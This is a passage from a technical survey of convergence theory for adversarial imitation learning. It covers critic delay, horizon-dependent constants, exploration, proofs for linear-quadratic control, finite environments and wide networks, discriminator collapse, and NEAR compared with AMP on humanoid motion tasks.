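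To use both slopes, their method writes the action as a mean plus scaled noise, so that the gradient can pass through the random draw. It also trains a forward model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The gradient can then run backwards through the whole episode and credit each action for its effect on later states. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the method reached a return of 3,670 from four demonstrations, compared with 3,614 for GAIL. GAIL was already close to the expert on this task, so the result does not show how much the blocked gradient reduces GAIL's performance.

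The forward model introduces errors of its own. Like the discriminator, it trains on data that change with the policy, and Baram and colleagues note that this makes the problem of changing data worse. Their method limits the effect of the model's errors by taking states from the real environment and using the model only for gradients, as Saxena and colleagues explain. Dyna-AIL also trains the policy on episodes that the model generates. On Hopper, learning was more erratic with 50-step generated episodes than with shorter ones, whereas on Half-Cheetah episode length made little difference.

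Even accurate gradients can grow exponentially over long episodes, through the compounding variations that Blondé and colleagues describe. Restoring the chain therefore replaces sampling noise with model error and, in some environments, exploding gradients.

### A return that is not convex in the policy

In a two-step task, the agent takes action 1 at the first step with probability p₁ and at the second with probability p₂. A wrong action ends the episode, and only completing both steps earns a reward of 1. Without discounting, the expected return is

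p₁p₂

The return p₁p₂ is neither convex nor concave in the action probabilities. Its matrix of second derivatives has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) and eigenvalues 1 and −1, so the return curves upwards in one direction and downwards in another. For example, the policy (1/2, 1/2) has a return of 1/4. It is halfway between (0, 0) and (1, 1), whose returns of 0 and 1 average 1/2, and also halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose returns are both 0. The return is still linear in the occupancy measure, because p₁p₂ is how often the agent takes action 1 at the second step.

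A GAN's payoff is not convex in its generator's network weights either. The proof by Goodfellow and colleagues avoids this problem by treating the generator as a table of probabilities, one for each possible sample. For a fixed discriminator, the payoff is linear in those probabilities. Storing a policy as a table of action probabilities does not make the payoff linear, because it still contains the product p₁p₂. The minimax theorem and the no-regret argument for averages therefore do not apply to action probabilities, though they still apply to occupancy measures.

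Sequential control has less effect on theorems about convergence from nearby starting points. If episodes have equal length and there is no entropy bonus, GAIL's flat reward at the desired state gives the policy's payoff no curvature, so the eigenvalue test works as it does for a GAN. A reward that is not flat can push the policy away from the resting point. In the example, if completing both steps earns a reward of w, the policy's part of the Jacobian has eigenvalues w and −w, and the positive eigenvalue makes the resting point unstable.

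For global results, the usual replacement for convexity is gradient dominance. A function f that the policy player minimises has this property if, for some constant C and every policy θ,

f(θ) − f(θ*) ≤ C × max over θ′ of ⟨θ − θ′, ∇f(θ)⟩

where θ* is the best policy. The maximum on the right is the largest improvement that a straight-line approximation predicts. If no such improvement exists, the policy is already optimal, even though f is not convex. Guan and colleagues prove this property for the policy's loss against the best reward, when the policy is a table of action probabilities.

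*Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis et al., 2025) uses the linear structure more directly. It studies two agents who act in the same environment, with payoffs that are convex or concave in occupancy measures. The method subtracts a penalty on the square of one player's occupancy measure, which makes the payoff strongly concave in that measure even though the players still update their action probabilities. That player then has a single best response, which changes gradually as the opponent's policy changes. Non-convexity therefore invalidates the simplest global proofs, but the occupancy measure can be used to repair them.

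### Correlated and second-hand data

Most GAN theory assumes exact averages or independent samples, but consecutive states in an episode resemble each other, so they carry less information than the same number of independent samples. If neighbouring state-action pairs have a correlation of 0.9 that decays geometrically with distance, 5,000 consecutive pairs estimate an average about as precisely as 260 independent ones. Guan and colleagues handle this by assuming the state distribution approaches its long-run limit at a geometric rate under every policy. Correlation then only adds error terms that shrink as the batch grows.

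The learner's data also shift as its policy changes, just as a GAN's generated data shift as its generator changes. But a generator can produce fresh samples with little compute, while a policy has to interact with the environment to get them. Off-policy methods therefore reuse old transitions from a replay buffer. This changes the discriminator's objective, because it learns to separate the expert from a mixture of past policies instead of from the current policy.

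Replay can turn rotation into an outward spiral. In the one-state game, suppose replay makes the reward player respond to the average of p over the last unit of time, about a sixth of a cycle. This average lags behind the current policy, so w keeps rising after the learner passes the expert's frequency. In continuous time, the swings then grow about fourfold with every cycle. With damping from the quadratic reward penalty at κ = 0.5, the players still converge if the buffer covers less than about 1.1 units of time.

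*Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (Chen, Giammarino and colleagues, 2024) proves that a limited buffer preserves low regret. In each round, the reward player takes a gradient step against the N most recent policies, weighted equally. The policy player uses multiplicative weights in each state, with a step size of order 1/√K, where K is the number of rounds. Consecutive policies therefore differ by order 1/√K, and the drift across a buffer of N policies is of order N/√K, which vanishes only if N grows more slowly than √K.

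For an episode of H steps, S states, A actions and B new episodes per round, their bound contains two terms that depend on N:

H²A(N − 1)√K + √(H³SAK/(BN))

The first term is the error from using old policies, and the second is the sampling error, which falls as the buffer supplies more data. Their sum is smallest when N is of order (S/(HAB))^(1/3), so the best buffer length increases with the size of the state space.

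In tests on empty grid rooms of 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 9 × 9 squares, a learner with a buffer of 32 policies matched the expert after about 1,000 interactions. Without old data, the learner needed 10,000 in the smallest room and more in the larger ones. Chen and colleagues say these results fit their formula because small buffers did worse in larger rooms. However, if the unstated constants are ignored, the formula gives a buffer size N below 1 in all three rooms, so it badly underestimates the useful size. On three simulated robots, every buffer they tried did better than fresh data alone. A buffer containing all past policies also worked, although the proof does not cover it.

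The proof depends on small policy steps. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) states that convergence proofs for adversarial methods require such steps in general. It proposes a formulation without a saddle point, whose convergence does not depend on that restriction. In simulated robot tasks, the offline version of this formulation seemed to perform best with many policy and discriminator updates per round.

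### The critic as a third learner

GAN theorems describe two learners, but an off-policy imitation method has three. The algorithm that Blondé and colleagues study repeats these updates on batches from the replay buffer:

1. The discriminator takes a step that raises E_expert[log D] + E_replay[log(1 − D)], less a gradient penalty.
2. The critic moves its estimate Q(s,a) towards r(s,a) + γQ′(s′, π(s′)). Here r is the reward from the latest discriminator, s′ is the recorded next state, and Q′ is a copy of the critic that changes more slowly.
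3. The policy changes its action in each state in the direction that raises Q.

The policy therefore responds to the reward only through the critic, and with a delay.

The one-state game can include this delay. Let the critic's estimate c follow the reward at speed k, and let the policy follow c:

dw/dt = q − p, dc/dt = k(w − c), dp/dt = c

The eigenvalues solve x³ + kx² + k = 0. For every positive k, two of them have positive real parts, so any lag in the critic turns the circle into an outward spiral. At k = 10, the swings grow by about 36% per cycle. If the reward has the quadratic penalty (κ/2)w², the players converge exactly when

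k > 1/κ − κ

The critic's speed must exceed 1.5 when κ = 0.5 and 9.9 when κ = 0.1. A GAN theorem that establishes damping for two players therefore does not guarantee convergence once a critic is added. The damping must also be strong enough to offset the critic's delay.

Longer tasks add another delay because the critic needs repeated updates to carry a new reward back to earlier states. One exact update of every value is guaranteed only to shrink the largest error to γ times its previous size, so halving that error can take 7 updates when γ is 0.9 and 69 when γ is 0.99.

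Blondé and colleagues tested whether rescaling the critic's values would help it follow the changing reward. Neither of the two methods they tried improved results, and both did significantly worse on Hopper and Walker 2D. They attribute this to the methods' use of running averages, which still include rewards from old discriminators and slow the critic's response.

Zhou and colleagues' algorithm avoids the delay by refitting all its values to the latest reward in every episode. This requires more computation and a strong assumption called Bellman completeness, meaning that the critic's function class contains the exact target for every reward in the reward class and every next-step value the algorithm might use. A neural network of fixed size may not satisfy this assumption.

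Delay also arises in games without a critic. *Linear Convergence in Games with Delayed Feedback via Extra Prediction* (2026) studies zero-sum games with linear payoffs, in which players see their rewards a fixed number of steps late, and compensates for the delay by predicting further ahead. It assumes that players see the reward of every action. *Gradient-free Online Learning in Games with Delayed Rewards* (2020) studies a harder case that earlier work had left open, in which players see only the rewards of the actions they choose, and see them late. An imitation policy is closer to this second case, though its critic's delay is neither fixed nor known.

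### Constants that grow with the horizon

Convergence theorems use smoothness constants, which bound how quickly each player's gradient changes when the parameters change. Larger constants require smaller steps. A policy's constants can be very large because one action affects many later states.

A robot that must stay upright shows how this happens. Suppose it falls with probability e at each step and never gets up. Its discounted time upright is 1/(1 − γ(1 − e)). With γ = 0.9, raising e from 0 to 0.01 reduces this time from 10 to 9.2. With γ = 0.99, the same change reduces it from 100 to 50. The magnitude of the slope at e = 0 is γ/(1 − γ)², which is 90 for γ = 0.9 and 9,900 for γ = 0.99.

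Guan and colleagues derive the constants for GAIL when the policy is a table of action probabilities. Their bound on how fast the policy's gradient can change grows as 1/(1 − γ)², whether the policy or the reward is varied. For the reward player's gradient, the bound grows as 1/(1 − γ), apart from a term for the reward penalty. The accompanying table shows how these factors affect the rest of their analysis. Its last four rows give the factors for reaching a fixed error in the return, with everything else held constant.

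| Quantity | Factor | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness bound, policy's gradient | 1/(1 − γ)² | 100 | 10,000 |
| Smoothness bound, reward player's gradient | 1/(1 − γ) | 10 | 100 |
| Reward updates per round | 1/(1 − γ)² | 100 | 10,000 |
| Rounds with projected policy gradient | 1/(1 − γ)⁶ | 10⁶ | 10¹² |
| Rounds with trust-region updates | 1/(1 − γ)⁴ | 10⁴ | 10⁸ |
| Rounds with trust-region updates and an entropy bonus | 1/(1 − γ)³ | 10³ | 10⁶ |

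These factors multiply other constants and do not predict actual training times. Part of the growth reflects the scale of the return, whose maximum is proportional to 1/(1 − γ). If the permitted error grows in the same proportion, moving from γ = 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the rounds for projected policy gradient by 10,000 instead of a million. It multiplies the rounds for both kinds of trust-region update by 100.

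The step sizes also shrink as γ approaches 1. For projected policy gradient, the prescribed policy step is 1/(L₁₁ + L₁₂L₂₁/μ). Here L₁₁ and L₁₂ are the policy's smoothness constants, L₂₁ describes how the reward player's gradient responds to the policy, and μ is the curvature of the payoff in the reward's parameters. The product in the denominator grows as 1/(1 − γ)³. When this term dominates, moving from γ = 0.9 to 0.99 reduces the permitted step a thousandfold. The original GAIL runs nevertheless finished within 1,500 rounds, so these worst-case bounds are far too pessimistic for those tasks.

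A long horizon therefore worsens the constants but does not invalidate the theorem. Natural-gradient and trust-region updates reduce the effect. For a fixed reward between 0 and 1 and exact gradients, *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* proves that natural policy gradient comes within ε of the optimal return after at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) steps, regardless of the number of states. For an error of 1% of the maximum return, the bound is 2,000 steps at γ = 0.9 and 20,000 at γ = 0.99.

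When the learner has to explore an unknown environment, the amount of data it needs grows faster with the horizon, or episode length. In Zhou and colleagues' bound, the number of learner episodes grows as the fifth power of episode length, while the number of demonstrations grows linearly. Doubling the episode length therefore multiplies the learner episodes by 32 and the demonstrations by 2, if the regularisation and the complexity of the function classes stay fixed.

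Without discounting, there may be no finite constant. Cai and colleagues study linear systems in which a poor intermediate policy can make the state grow without limit and the total cost infinite. Their proof therefore requires step sizes that keep every intermediate policy stable.

### States the learner never reaches

A GAN's generator can receive a useful gradient at any sample it produces, which may lead it towards data it has never generated. But a policy learns only from the states it visits, so if it never reaches the states where it must improve, accurate rewards there have no effect.

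In the two-step task, the gradient of the return p₁p₂ is (p₂, p₁), which is zero at (0, 0), the worst policy. Changing only one action there doesn't raise the return, because success requires both. With H steps, the return is the product of H probabilities. If all of them start at 1/2 and follow the exact gradient, reaching the optimum takes 0.7 units of time for H = 2 and about 14,600 for H = 20. With sampled episodes, only about one in a million would initially reach the reward at H = 20.

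Demonstrations can make exploration much easier. Suppose the learned reward is 1 for every correct action, as if the discriminator had recognised each recorded step. The learner is then rewarded for the first correct action even before it has completed the task. Once it takes that action reliably, it reaches the second state often enough to learn the next one. At H = 20, exact gradient steps now take at most 10 units of time. This advantage disappears if the reward cannot distinguish the early steps, or if the learner must first pass through states that the expert never visited.

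*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* measures the difficulty with the distribution mismatch coefficient, which is the largest value over all states of

(share of time an optimal policy spends in the state)/(probability of starting there)

With exact gradients and a fixed reward, the bound on the number of projected policy gradient steps grows as the square of this coefficient. The paper also proves that methods using only ordinary gradients cannot avoid some such dependence. In the two-step task, starting a fraction δ of episodes in the second state restores gradient dominance with a constant of at most 1/δ. If δ is 0.01, this constant can be 100, and if δ is 0, no finite constant is enough.

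Choosing good starting states normally requires knowing where an optimal policy goes. In imitation learning, the demonstrations provide this information. Restarting a simulator from recorded states can therefore keep the coefficient moderate, but a physical robot often can't restart in the middle of a movement.

Natural policy gradient avoids the coefficient when the action values are exact, because its step in a state does not depend on how often the policy visits that state. When a function approximator cannot represent those values exactly, the coefficient multiplies the approximation error. The update can still change the policy in a rarely visited state, but choosing a change that helps requires accurate action values there.

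Other remedies make the learner visit more states. Kalogiannis and colleagues assume that episodes can start in any state and that both players sometimes choose actions at random. Chen and colleagues, like Zhou and colleagues, use an exploration bonus that shrinks as data accumulate, so the learner stops seeking out a pair once its value is well known. The bonus is easy to calculate when the algorithm can count visits in a table. In a large environment, calculating it requires measuring how much two plausible value functions could still differ on a pair, which is difficult for a neural network.

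Poor exploration invalidates a global guarantee, because training can stop at a policy far from the expert's. It matters less for local theorems, since a learner whose policy is close to the expert's already visits most of the expert's states.

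## Cases where convergence to the expert has been proved

A policy's return is not convex in its action probabilities, so general min-max theory guarantees only that training approaches a stationary point, where neither player's gradient points to an improvement. The learner's policy at such a point can be far from the expert's. Proofs that training reaches the expert rely on extra structure in the environment, the reward or the networks. The theorems below all use the linear payoff (the expert's return minus the learner's) and subtract a penalty on the reward's parameters.

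### Without special structure: a stationary point

*On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) allows almost any smooth policy network. The reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, with a quadratic penalty on the weights. Each round takes one gradient step on the reward and then one on the policy. After about 1/ε rounds, each using about 1/ε samples, the two players' expected squared gradients sum to less than ε in at least one round, though not necessarily the last. Halving ε therefore takes about four times as many samples.

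The proof measures progress with a potential function, which adds to the payoff multiples of the squared lengths of both players' latest moves. The payoff alone is not enough, because the reward player raises it and the policy player lowers it. Apart from sampling noise, the potential falls in every round if the policy learns slowly enough. The step-size ratio τ must be at least (30L + 5)/κ, where L limits how fast the policy's gradient can change. With L = 1 and κ = 0.3, the penalty in the paper's experiments, τ must be at least 117.

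A very poor policy can still have a small gradient. In the two-step task, suppose the learned reward is 1 for completing both steps and the policy stores a logit for each action probability. A policy that takes each correct action with probability 0.01 succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, yet its squared gradient is only 2 × 10⁻⁸.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on two classic control tasks, Acrobot and MountainCar, and on Hopper. They obtained fixed features by freezing the first two layers of a randomly initialised network and training only the last. One reward step per policy update worked about as well as ten. Training the whole reward network gave slightly higher returns but was less stable and took longer to converge. They updated the policy with proximal policy optimisation, which the theorem does not cover.

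### Gradient domination

Gradient domination, or gradient dominance, is the usual replacement for convexity in global proofs. A common version uses the squared gradient:

f(x) − f(x*) ≤ C‖∇f(x)‖²

where x* is the minimum and C is a constant. For example, x² + 3 sin²x is not convex, but its slope is zero only at its minimum, x = 0.

For a fixed reward, the policy's problem has this property in some environments. But in imitation learning the reward changes during training, so a proof must also show that these changes do not undo the policy's progress.

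### Linear-quadratic control

Cai and colleagues do this for linear-quadratic control, a standard model of steering a physical system. From state x, action u leads to the next state Ax + Bu, and each step costs xᵀQx + uᵀRu. The policy is u = −Kx, where K is a matrix of feedback gains. The expert's gains are optimal for some unknown Q and R within known limits. The learned cost takes the place of the learned reward. Each round takes a gradient step of size η on K and then one of size τη on Q and R. A strongly convex penalty keeps Q and R near preferred values.

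Under conditions on the step sizes and the range of costs, the last iterates of the policy and the cost converge to a unique saddle point, starting from any controller that keeps the system stable. The squared gradient first falls below ε within ζ/ε rounds, where ζ is a constant. Later, the distance to the saddle point shrinks by at least a constant factor each round, provided the final cost lies strictly inside its limits and a technical condition holds. The abstract describes this as a global linear rate, but the theorem does not bound when the linear phase begins.

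The proof has three main parts:

1. For any fixed cost, gradient domination implies that the only stationary controller is the optimal one. For any fixed controller, the penalty leaves only one best cost. Together these facts rule out a second saddle point.
2. A potential function like the one that Chen and colleagues use falls in every round, so both players' moves shrink to zero.
3. A limit on τ keeps every intermediate controller stable.

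A one-dimensional example shows why τ matters. Let the next state be x + u, with u = −kx, so each step multiplies the state by 1 − k. The system is stable if k is between 0 and 2. Each step costs cx² + u², and the cost player adjusts c. If x² averages 1 at the start, its expected sum over the whole run is 1/(k(2 − k)), and the total cost is

(c + k²)/(k(2 − k))

The optimal gain for a given c satisfies k² = c(1 − k). In this example, there is no penalty and η = 0.1. The expert uses k = 0.5, which is optimal for c = 0.5. The learner starts with c = 0.1 and the corresponding optimal gain, k = 0.27. The learner's sum of x² is 2.14, compared with 1.33 for the expert, so the cost player raises c.

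With τ = 1, c rises to 0.18 in the first round. The learner then increases its gain gradually and comes within 0.01 of the expert's after about 30 rounds. With τ = 40, c jumps to 3.3. The next policy step raises the gain k to 2.43, so the state alternates in sign and grows in magnitude by 43% at every step. The policy step was in the right direction, but the new cost made it far too large.

The general proof limits τ so that the total cost stays below a fixed ceiling. Each policy step lowers the total cost, but each cost step can raise it. If τ is small enough, the largest possible rise in one round shrinks to zero as the total cost approaches the ceiling. Cai and colleagues call this a self-enforcing mechanism because it keeps the system stable without an explicit penalty on unstable controllers.

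The ceiling argument is very conservative. If c can range from 0.1 to 1, it requires τ to be below about 0.00005 in the example, although τ = 1 works well.

The potential function also sets a lower limit on τ, and this limit falls as the penalty on the cost gets stronger. τ can satisfy both limits only if the costs vary little compared with their size. With the example's starting values, c would have to stay in a range less than 0.0001 wide, so the theorem does not cover the successful run, in which c moves from 0.1 to 0.5. In effect, the learner would have to know the expert's cost almost exactly before training.

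The example converges without a penalty because the total cost is curved in the policy's gain. At the saddle point this curvature is 5.3, and with τ = 1 the eigenvalues are real (−0.68 and −4.65), so there is no rotation. In the one-state game with a linear payoff, the payoff has no curvature for either player, and the players cycle.

The penalty can also move the saddle point away from the expert. Cai and colleagues show that the saddle point's policy equals the expert's without a penalty, but their convergence theorem requires one. In the example, a penalty of (κ/2)(c − 0.1)² pulls c towards its starting value, and the learner converges to k = 0.481 for κ = 0.1 and 0.413 for κ = 1. The learner's policy equals the expert's only if the expert is optimal for the cost that minimises the penalty.

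### Finite environments

Guan and colleagues study finite Markov decision processes in which the reward may be nonlinear in its parameters. They assume that the payoff is strongly concave in those parameters, meaning that it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount μ in every direction. There is then a single best choice of reward parameters in response to each policy.

The algorithm has two loops. In the inner loop, the reward starts from an arbitrary value and takes many gradient steps against the current policy. The outer loop then takes one policy step. If the payoff's smoothness constant in the reward parameters is ten times μ, each reward step is guaranteed to reduce the squared error by at least one part in 800. At that rate, a hundredfold reduction takes about 3,700 steps, and the algorithm repeats them for every policy update.

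Because the inner loop nearly completes the reward player's response, the policy in effect descends a single function. This function, g(π), is the payoff of π against its best reward. For any fixed reward, the policy's problem is gradient dominated if the policy is a table of action probabilities. The proof extends this property to g as follows:

1. Fix the best reward against π, and let v be the lowest payoff that any policy can achieve against it. Then v is at most g(π*), where π* is the policy that minimises g, because π* could do no worse against this reward than against its own worst one.
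2. The gap g(π) − g(π*) is therefore at most g(π) − v, the excess for a single fixed reward.
3. Gradient domination bounds this excess, and the gradient of g equals the policy gradient under the fixed reward.

The constant in the bound is 1/(1 − γ) divided by the smallest starting probability of any state. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 equally likely starting states, it is 100,000. If some state can never be a starting state, the constant is infinite, so the bound is only informative when every state has a positive starting probability. This condition is not listed among the theorems' assumptions.

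Guan and colleagues analyse four types of policy update. Projected policy gradient takes a gradient step, then moves the result to the nearest valid table of probabilities. The Frank–Wolfe version moves part of the way towards the policy that looks best according to the gradient, so it needs no projection. The trust-region version applies multiplicative weights to the estimated action values. Natural policy gradient applies a similar idea to a general policy network. The table gives the error in g after T rounds and the number of samples needed for an error of ε, leaving out constants, logarithms and horizon factors.

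| Policy update | Error after T rounds | Samples for error ε |
|---|---|---|
| Projected policy gradient | 1/√T | 1/ε⁴ |
| Frank–Wolfe | 1/√T | 1/ε⁴ |
| Trust region | 1/√T | 1/ε³ |
| Trust region with an entropy bonus | 1/T | 1/ε² |
| Natural policy gradient | 1/√T | 1/ε⁴ |

Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as many samples with projected policy gradient, but only 4 times as many with the regularised trust-region method. These figures are not fully comparable, because an entropy bonus changes the objective, and natural policy gradient has an additional error that depends on how well the policy network can represent the required update. The trust-region method's sample count also omits the action-value estimates that its update needs for every state-action pair in every round. The algorithm makes each estimate by starting an episode at that pair, which usually requires a simulator.

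These theorems bound the average of g over all rounds, so at least one policy from training meets the bound. Without an entropy bonus, g is convex in the occupancy measure, so the bound also covers the mixture of all the policies. It does not cover the final policy on its own, and it does not show whether the learned reward resembles the expert's.

Strong concavity is the most restrictive assumption for a neural-network reward. A quadratic penalty can provide it only if the penalty is stronger than the network's curvature. If the reward's gradient changes at a rate of at most L in its parameters, a penalty with curvature above 2L/(1 − γ) is enough, which is 200L when γ = 0.99. Such a strong penalty may leave the reward too flat to identify the expert's behaviour, and the bound on the learner's shortfall includes the largest value the penalty can take.

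### Very wide networks

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks*, prove a global convergence result for a neural-network reward without strong concavity. Separate two-layer networks represent the policy, the reward and the critic. In each round, the critic estimates the action values, then the policy takes one natural-gradient step and the reward takes one ordinary gradient step. After T rounds, the algorithm returns the mixture of all T policies.

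Their proof avoids the non-convexity with a formula from reinforcement learning called the performance difference lemma. For an expert π_E and any learner π,

expert's return − learner's return = Σ ρ_E(s) [π_E(a|s) − π(a|s)] Q(s,a)

The sum runs over all states and actions. ρ_E(s) is the expert's total occupancy of state s, and Q(s,a) is the learner's expected return after taking action a in s. In the two-step task, the learner takes the correct actions with probabilities p₁ and p₂. The formula gives (1 − p₁)p₂ for the first step and (1 − p₂) for the second, which sum to 1 − p₁p₂.

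The formula weights states by how often the expert visits them, and these weights do not change during training, so each state becomes a separate no-regret problem in which the learner competes with the expert's choice of action. Natural-gradient steps act approximately as multiplicative weights in each state. The proof of the regret bound tracks the KL divergence from the expert's action probabilities to the learner's. When the changes in this divergence are summed over the rounds, all the intermediate values cancel, leaving only the first and last. Even at the worst policy, p₁ = p₂ = 0, the formula gives a useful signal, because the correct action has the higher value at the second step.

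The learner can use this signal only if its critic is accurate in the expert's states. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that the learner visits those states often enough throughout training. They measure this by taking the ratio of the expert's visit frequency to the learner's and computing its root mean square over the learner's visits. If the expert spends half its time in a region where the learner spends 1%, the measure is about 5. If the learner never goes there, the measure is infinite.

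Very wide networks again make the payoff almost concave in the reward's parameters, because the weights need to move only slightly from their random starting values and the network's output is almost linear in such small changes. The environment's transition probabilities must also be linear in a class of random features, so that similar networks can represent the action values.

The mixture's worst-case shortfall falls as 1/√T, up to errors from the reward penalty, the sampling, the critic and the limited width, so training reaches a neighbourhood of the optimum. With no reward penalty, the remaining errors vanish as the batches and networks grow. The theorem covers returns under the rewards in the class but gives no guarantee for the learned reward.

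To keep the 1/√T rate over T rounds, the network's width must grow as T⁶. Ignoring constants, 100 rounds require 10¹² hidden units, far more than any real network has. At a fixed width m, the bound eventually gets worse with more training, because one of its error terms grows as T/m^(1/4). The bound is smallest after about m^(1/6) rounds, when it is of order m^(−1/12), so halving this minimum requires a network about 4,000 times as wide.

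The sampling requirement may also be larger than stated. The theorem lists an error of 1/√N for batches of N samples, but the lemma used to prove it gives N^(−1/4). With the lemma's bound, N must grow as T² instead of T to preserve the 1/√T rate.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Some recent work avoids the non-convexity by assuming that the policy responds optimally to each reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for entropy-regularised games, where the reward player minimises the learner's best regularised return minus the expert's return. For a fixed policy, the difference between the two returns is linear in the reward, so its maximum over policies is convex. If the reward is also linear in its parameters, the problem has no bad local minima.

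With deterministic transitions, the min-max problem is equivalent to maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning. With random transitions and finitely many demonstrations, the two objectives differ by a term that reflects chance in the recorded transitions. This term can make the likelihood problem non-convex, while the min-max problem stays convex.

For linear rewards, the paper also proves that the KL divergence between the expert's and learner's distributions over whole trajectories approaches its lowest achievable value at a rate of 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The theorem does not require the expert to visit every state, but it describes the exact solution and does not show that alternating gradient steps reach it.

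Li and colleagues, whose algorithm also plans exactly and whose guarantee also covers only the mixture policy, prove a lower bound for stochastic experts. In the worst case, any algorithm, however well it optimises, needs a number of demonstrations proportional to σ²/ε², where σ² is the variance of the expert's return and ε is the permitted gap. Their algorithm matches this dependence on σ² and ε.

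### How the assumptions compare with a robot task

The table compares the four theorems for loops of gradient steps. "Reward" includes the learned cost in linear-quadratic control.

| | Chen and colleagues | Cai and colleagues | Guan and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Quickly forgets its starting state | Linear dynamics | Finite (states may be continuous for natural gradient) | Transitions linear in random features |
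| Reward | Linear in fixed features | Quadratic in state and action | Payoff strongly concave in reward parameters | Very wide network |
| Policy | Smooth network | Linear feedback | Table, or smooth network for natural gradient | Very wide network |
| Reward steps per policy step | One | One | Many | One |
| Policy covered | Best round | Last iterate | Average performance over rounds | Mixture |
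| Guarantee for the reward | Small gradient only | Converges | None | None |
| Limit | Stationary point | Saddle point, which the penalty can shift | Global minimum of the penalised objective | Near the global optimum |

None of the four theorems covers a typical robotics setup, which combines continuous states and actions, contact with the ground, and deep networks of moderate width for the policy, reward and critic. The next table lists each theorem's main assumptions.

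| Assumption | Theorems that use it | Does it hold for the robot? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear dynamics | Cai | Roughly, for small movements around a fixed posture |
| Finitely many actions | Chen, Guan, Zhang | Only if the designer divides the motor commands into discrete levels |
| Payoff concave in the reward parameters | Chen, Cai, Guan | Not for a deep reward network without a strong penalty |
| Environment quickly forgets its starting state | Chen, Guan | Yes, if training restarts the robot at random times |
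| Episodes can start in any state | Guan, for projected gradient and Frank–Wolfe | Rarely, outside a simulator |
| Learner keeps visiting the expert's states | Zhang | Not guaranteed, especially early in training |
| Limited slope of log π(a\|s) in the policy's parameters | Chen, Guan for natural gradient | Not for the usual Gaussian policy |
| Width growing as T⁶ | Zhang | No |

Random restarts satisfy the fourth assumption even for a robot that cannot get up after a fall. If each step starts a new episode with probability 1 − γ, the influence of the original starting state fades at least as fast as γ^t under any policy.

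The Gaussian policy violates the slope condition because the slope of its log-density has no upper limit. At action a, the slope with respect to the mean u is (a − u)/s², where s is the standard deviation, so it becomes steeper as the policy becomes more deterministic. Limiting the commands and keeping the standard deviation above a minimum would fix this, but the learner could then no longer match a deterministic expert exactly.

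A designer can also make the payoff concave for the reward player by training only the last layer of the reward network and adding a quadratic penalty, as Chen and colleagues did in their experiments. The policy's problem remains non-convex, so the available guarantee is still only convergence to a stationary point.

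## How training collapses

When the players cycle, the learned reward still contains useful information. In the one-state game, the learner circles but its average converges to the expert's frequency. Even the oscillating returns in the C-GAIL experiments repeatedly reached good levels. Averaging does not fix a collapsed run, because the reward is either too flat to guide the policy or higher for some other behaviour than for the expert's. If it is higher for other behaviour, damping only makes the policy settle on the wrong behaviour sooner.

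### Perfect discrimination

The discriminator outputs D = σ(ℓ), where ℓ is its raw score. Scores of 0, −5 and −10 give D values of 1/2, 0.0067 and 0.000045. The table compares three common formulas for the learned reward. The last, ℓ itself, comes from AIRL, a relative of GAIL designed to recover reusable rewards.

| Raw score ℓ | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | −0.693 | 0 |
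| −5 | 0.0067 | −5.007 | −5 |
| −10 | 0.000045 | −10.000 | −10 |

GAIL's formula, −log(1 − D), is nearly flat when the discriminator confidently classifies the learner's data as the learner's. Raising a pair's score from −10 to −5 makes D about 150 times larger but adds only 0.0067 to the reward, so an error of 0.01 in the critic would hide the improvement. With the other two formulas, the same change adds about 5. Many policy-gradient programs rescale their estimates to a standard size, which restores the signal but magnifies the critic's errors by the same factor.

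Changing the reward formula does not help if the discriminator gives all of the learner's state-action pairs the same score, because the reward is then constant. In imitation learning with fixed-length episodes, a constant reward gives a policy gradient that averages to zero. Arjovsky and Bottou proved for GANs that when the real and generated data do not overlap, some discriminator separates them perfectly and has zero gradient on both.

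In *Noise-Conditioned Energy-Based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) tested for this problem in AMP, the adversarial method for motion imitation. They trained a simulated humanoid to walk from 74 motion clips, paused the policy's training after 0.5, 2 or 5 million samples, and retrained the discriminator against it. Within 75 iterations the discriminator's accuracy reached 100%, and both its slope and its output on the policy's motions fell towards zero.

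This result shows how a discriminator can behave when the policy is fixed. In ordinary training the policy keeps changing, which Diwan and colleagues suggest may be why adversarial methods still work. The test also covers only early training, since their full walking runs used 60 million samples. Gradient penalties and other regularisers can keep the discriminator from becoming this confident.

In a second test, they paused the policy but let the discriminator continue training. The rewards for the unchanged policy varied widely, although less when the policy had trained for longer. They also added noise to expert motions and found that the discriminator's average output fell with distance from the data, but individual outputs varied widely at each distance. A policy exploring near the expert's behaviour would therefore receive erratic rewards.

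### A reward learned in advance

NEAR removes the discriminator. Before any reinforcement learning, it adds Gaussian noise at 50 levels to the expert's motions and trains a network to predict the direction from each noisy motion back to the original. The network's output serves as a reward that rises as a motion gets closer to the expert's data. At a high noise level, the reward gives a useful signal even for the motions of an untrained policy. As the policy improves, the algorithm switches to lower noise levels, which give a more precise reward, and it switches back if the return drops.

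Diwan and colleagues compared NEAR with AMP over five runs per task. The table gives the average pose error in metres and its standard deviation across runs.

| Task | Motion clips | NEAR | AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 74 | 0.51 ± 0.15 | 0.51 ± 0.07 |
| Running | 26 | 0.62 ± 0.17 | 0.65 ± 0.01 |
| Left punch | 19 | 0.37 ± 0.05 | 0.32 ± 0.01 |
| Crane pose | 3 | 0.94 ± 0.15 | 0.82 ± 0.09 |
| Mummy walk | 1 | 0.66 ± 0.39 | 0.41 ± 0.01 |
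| Spin kick | 1 | 0.78 ± 0.05 | 0.58 ± 0.10 |

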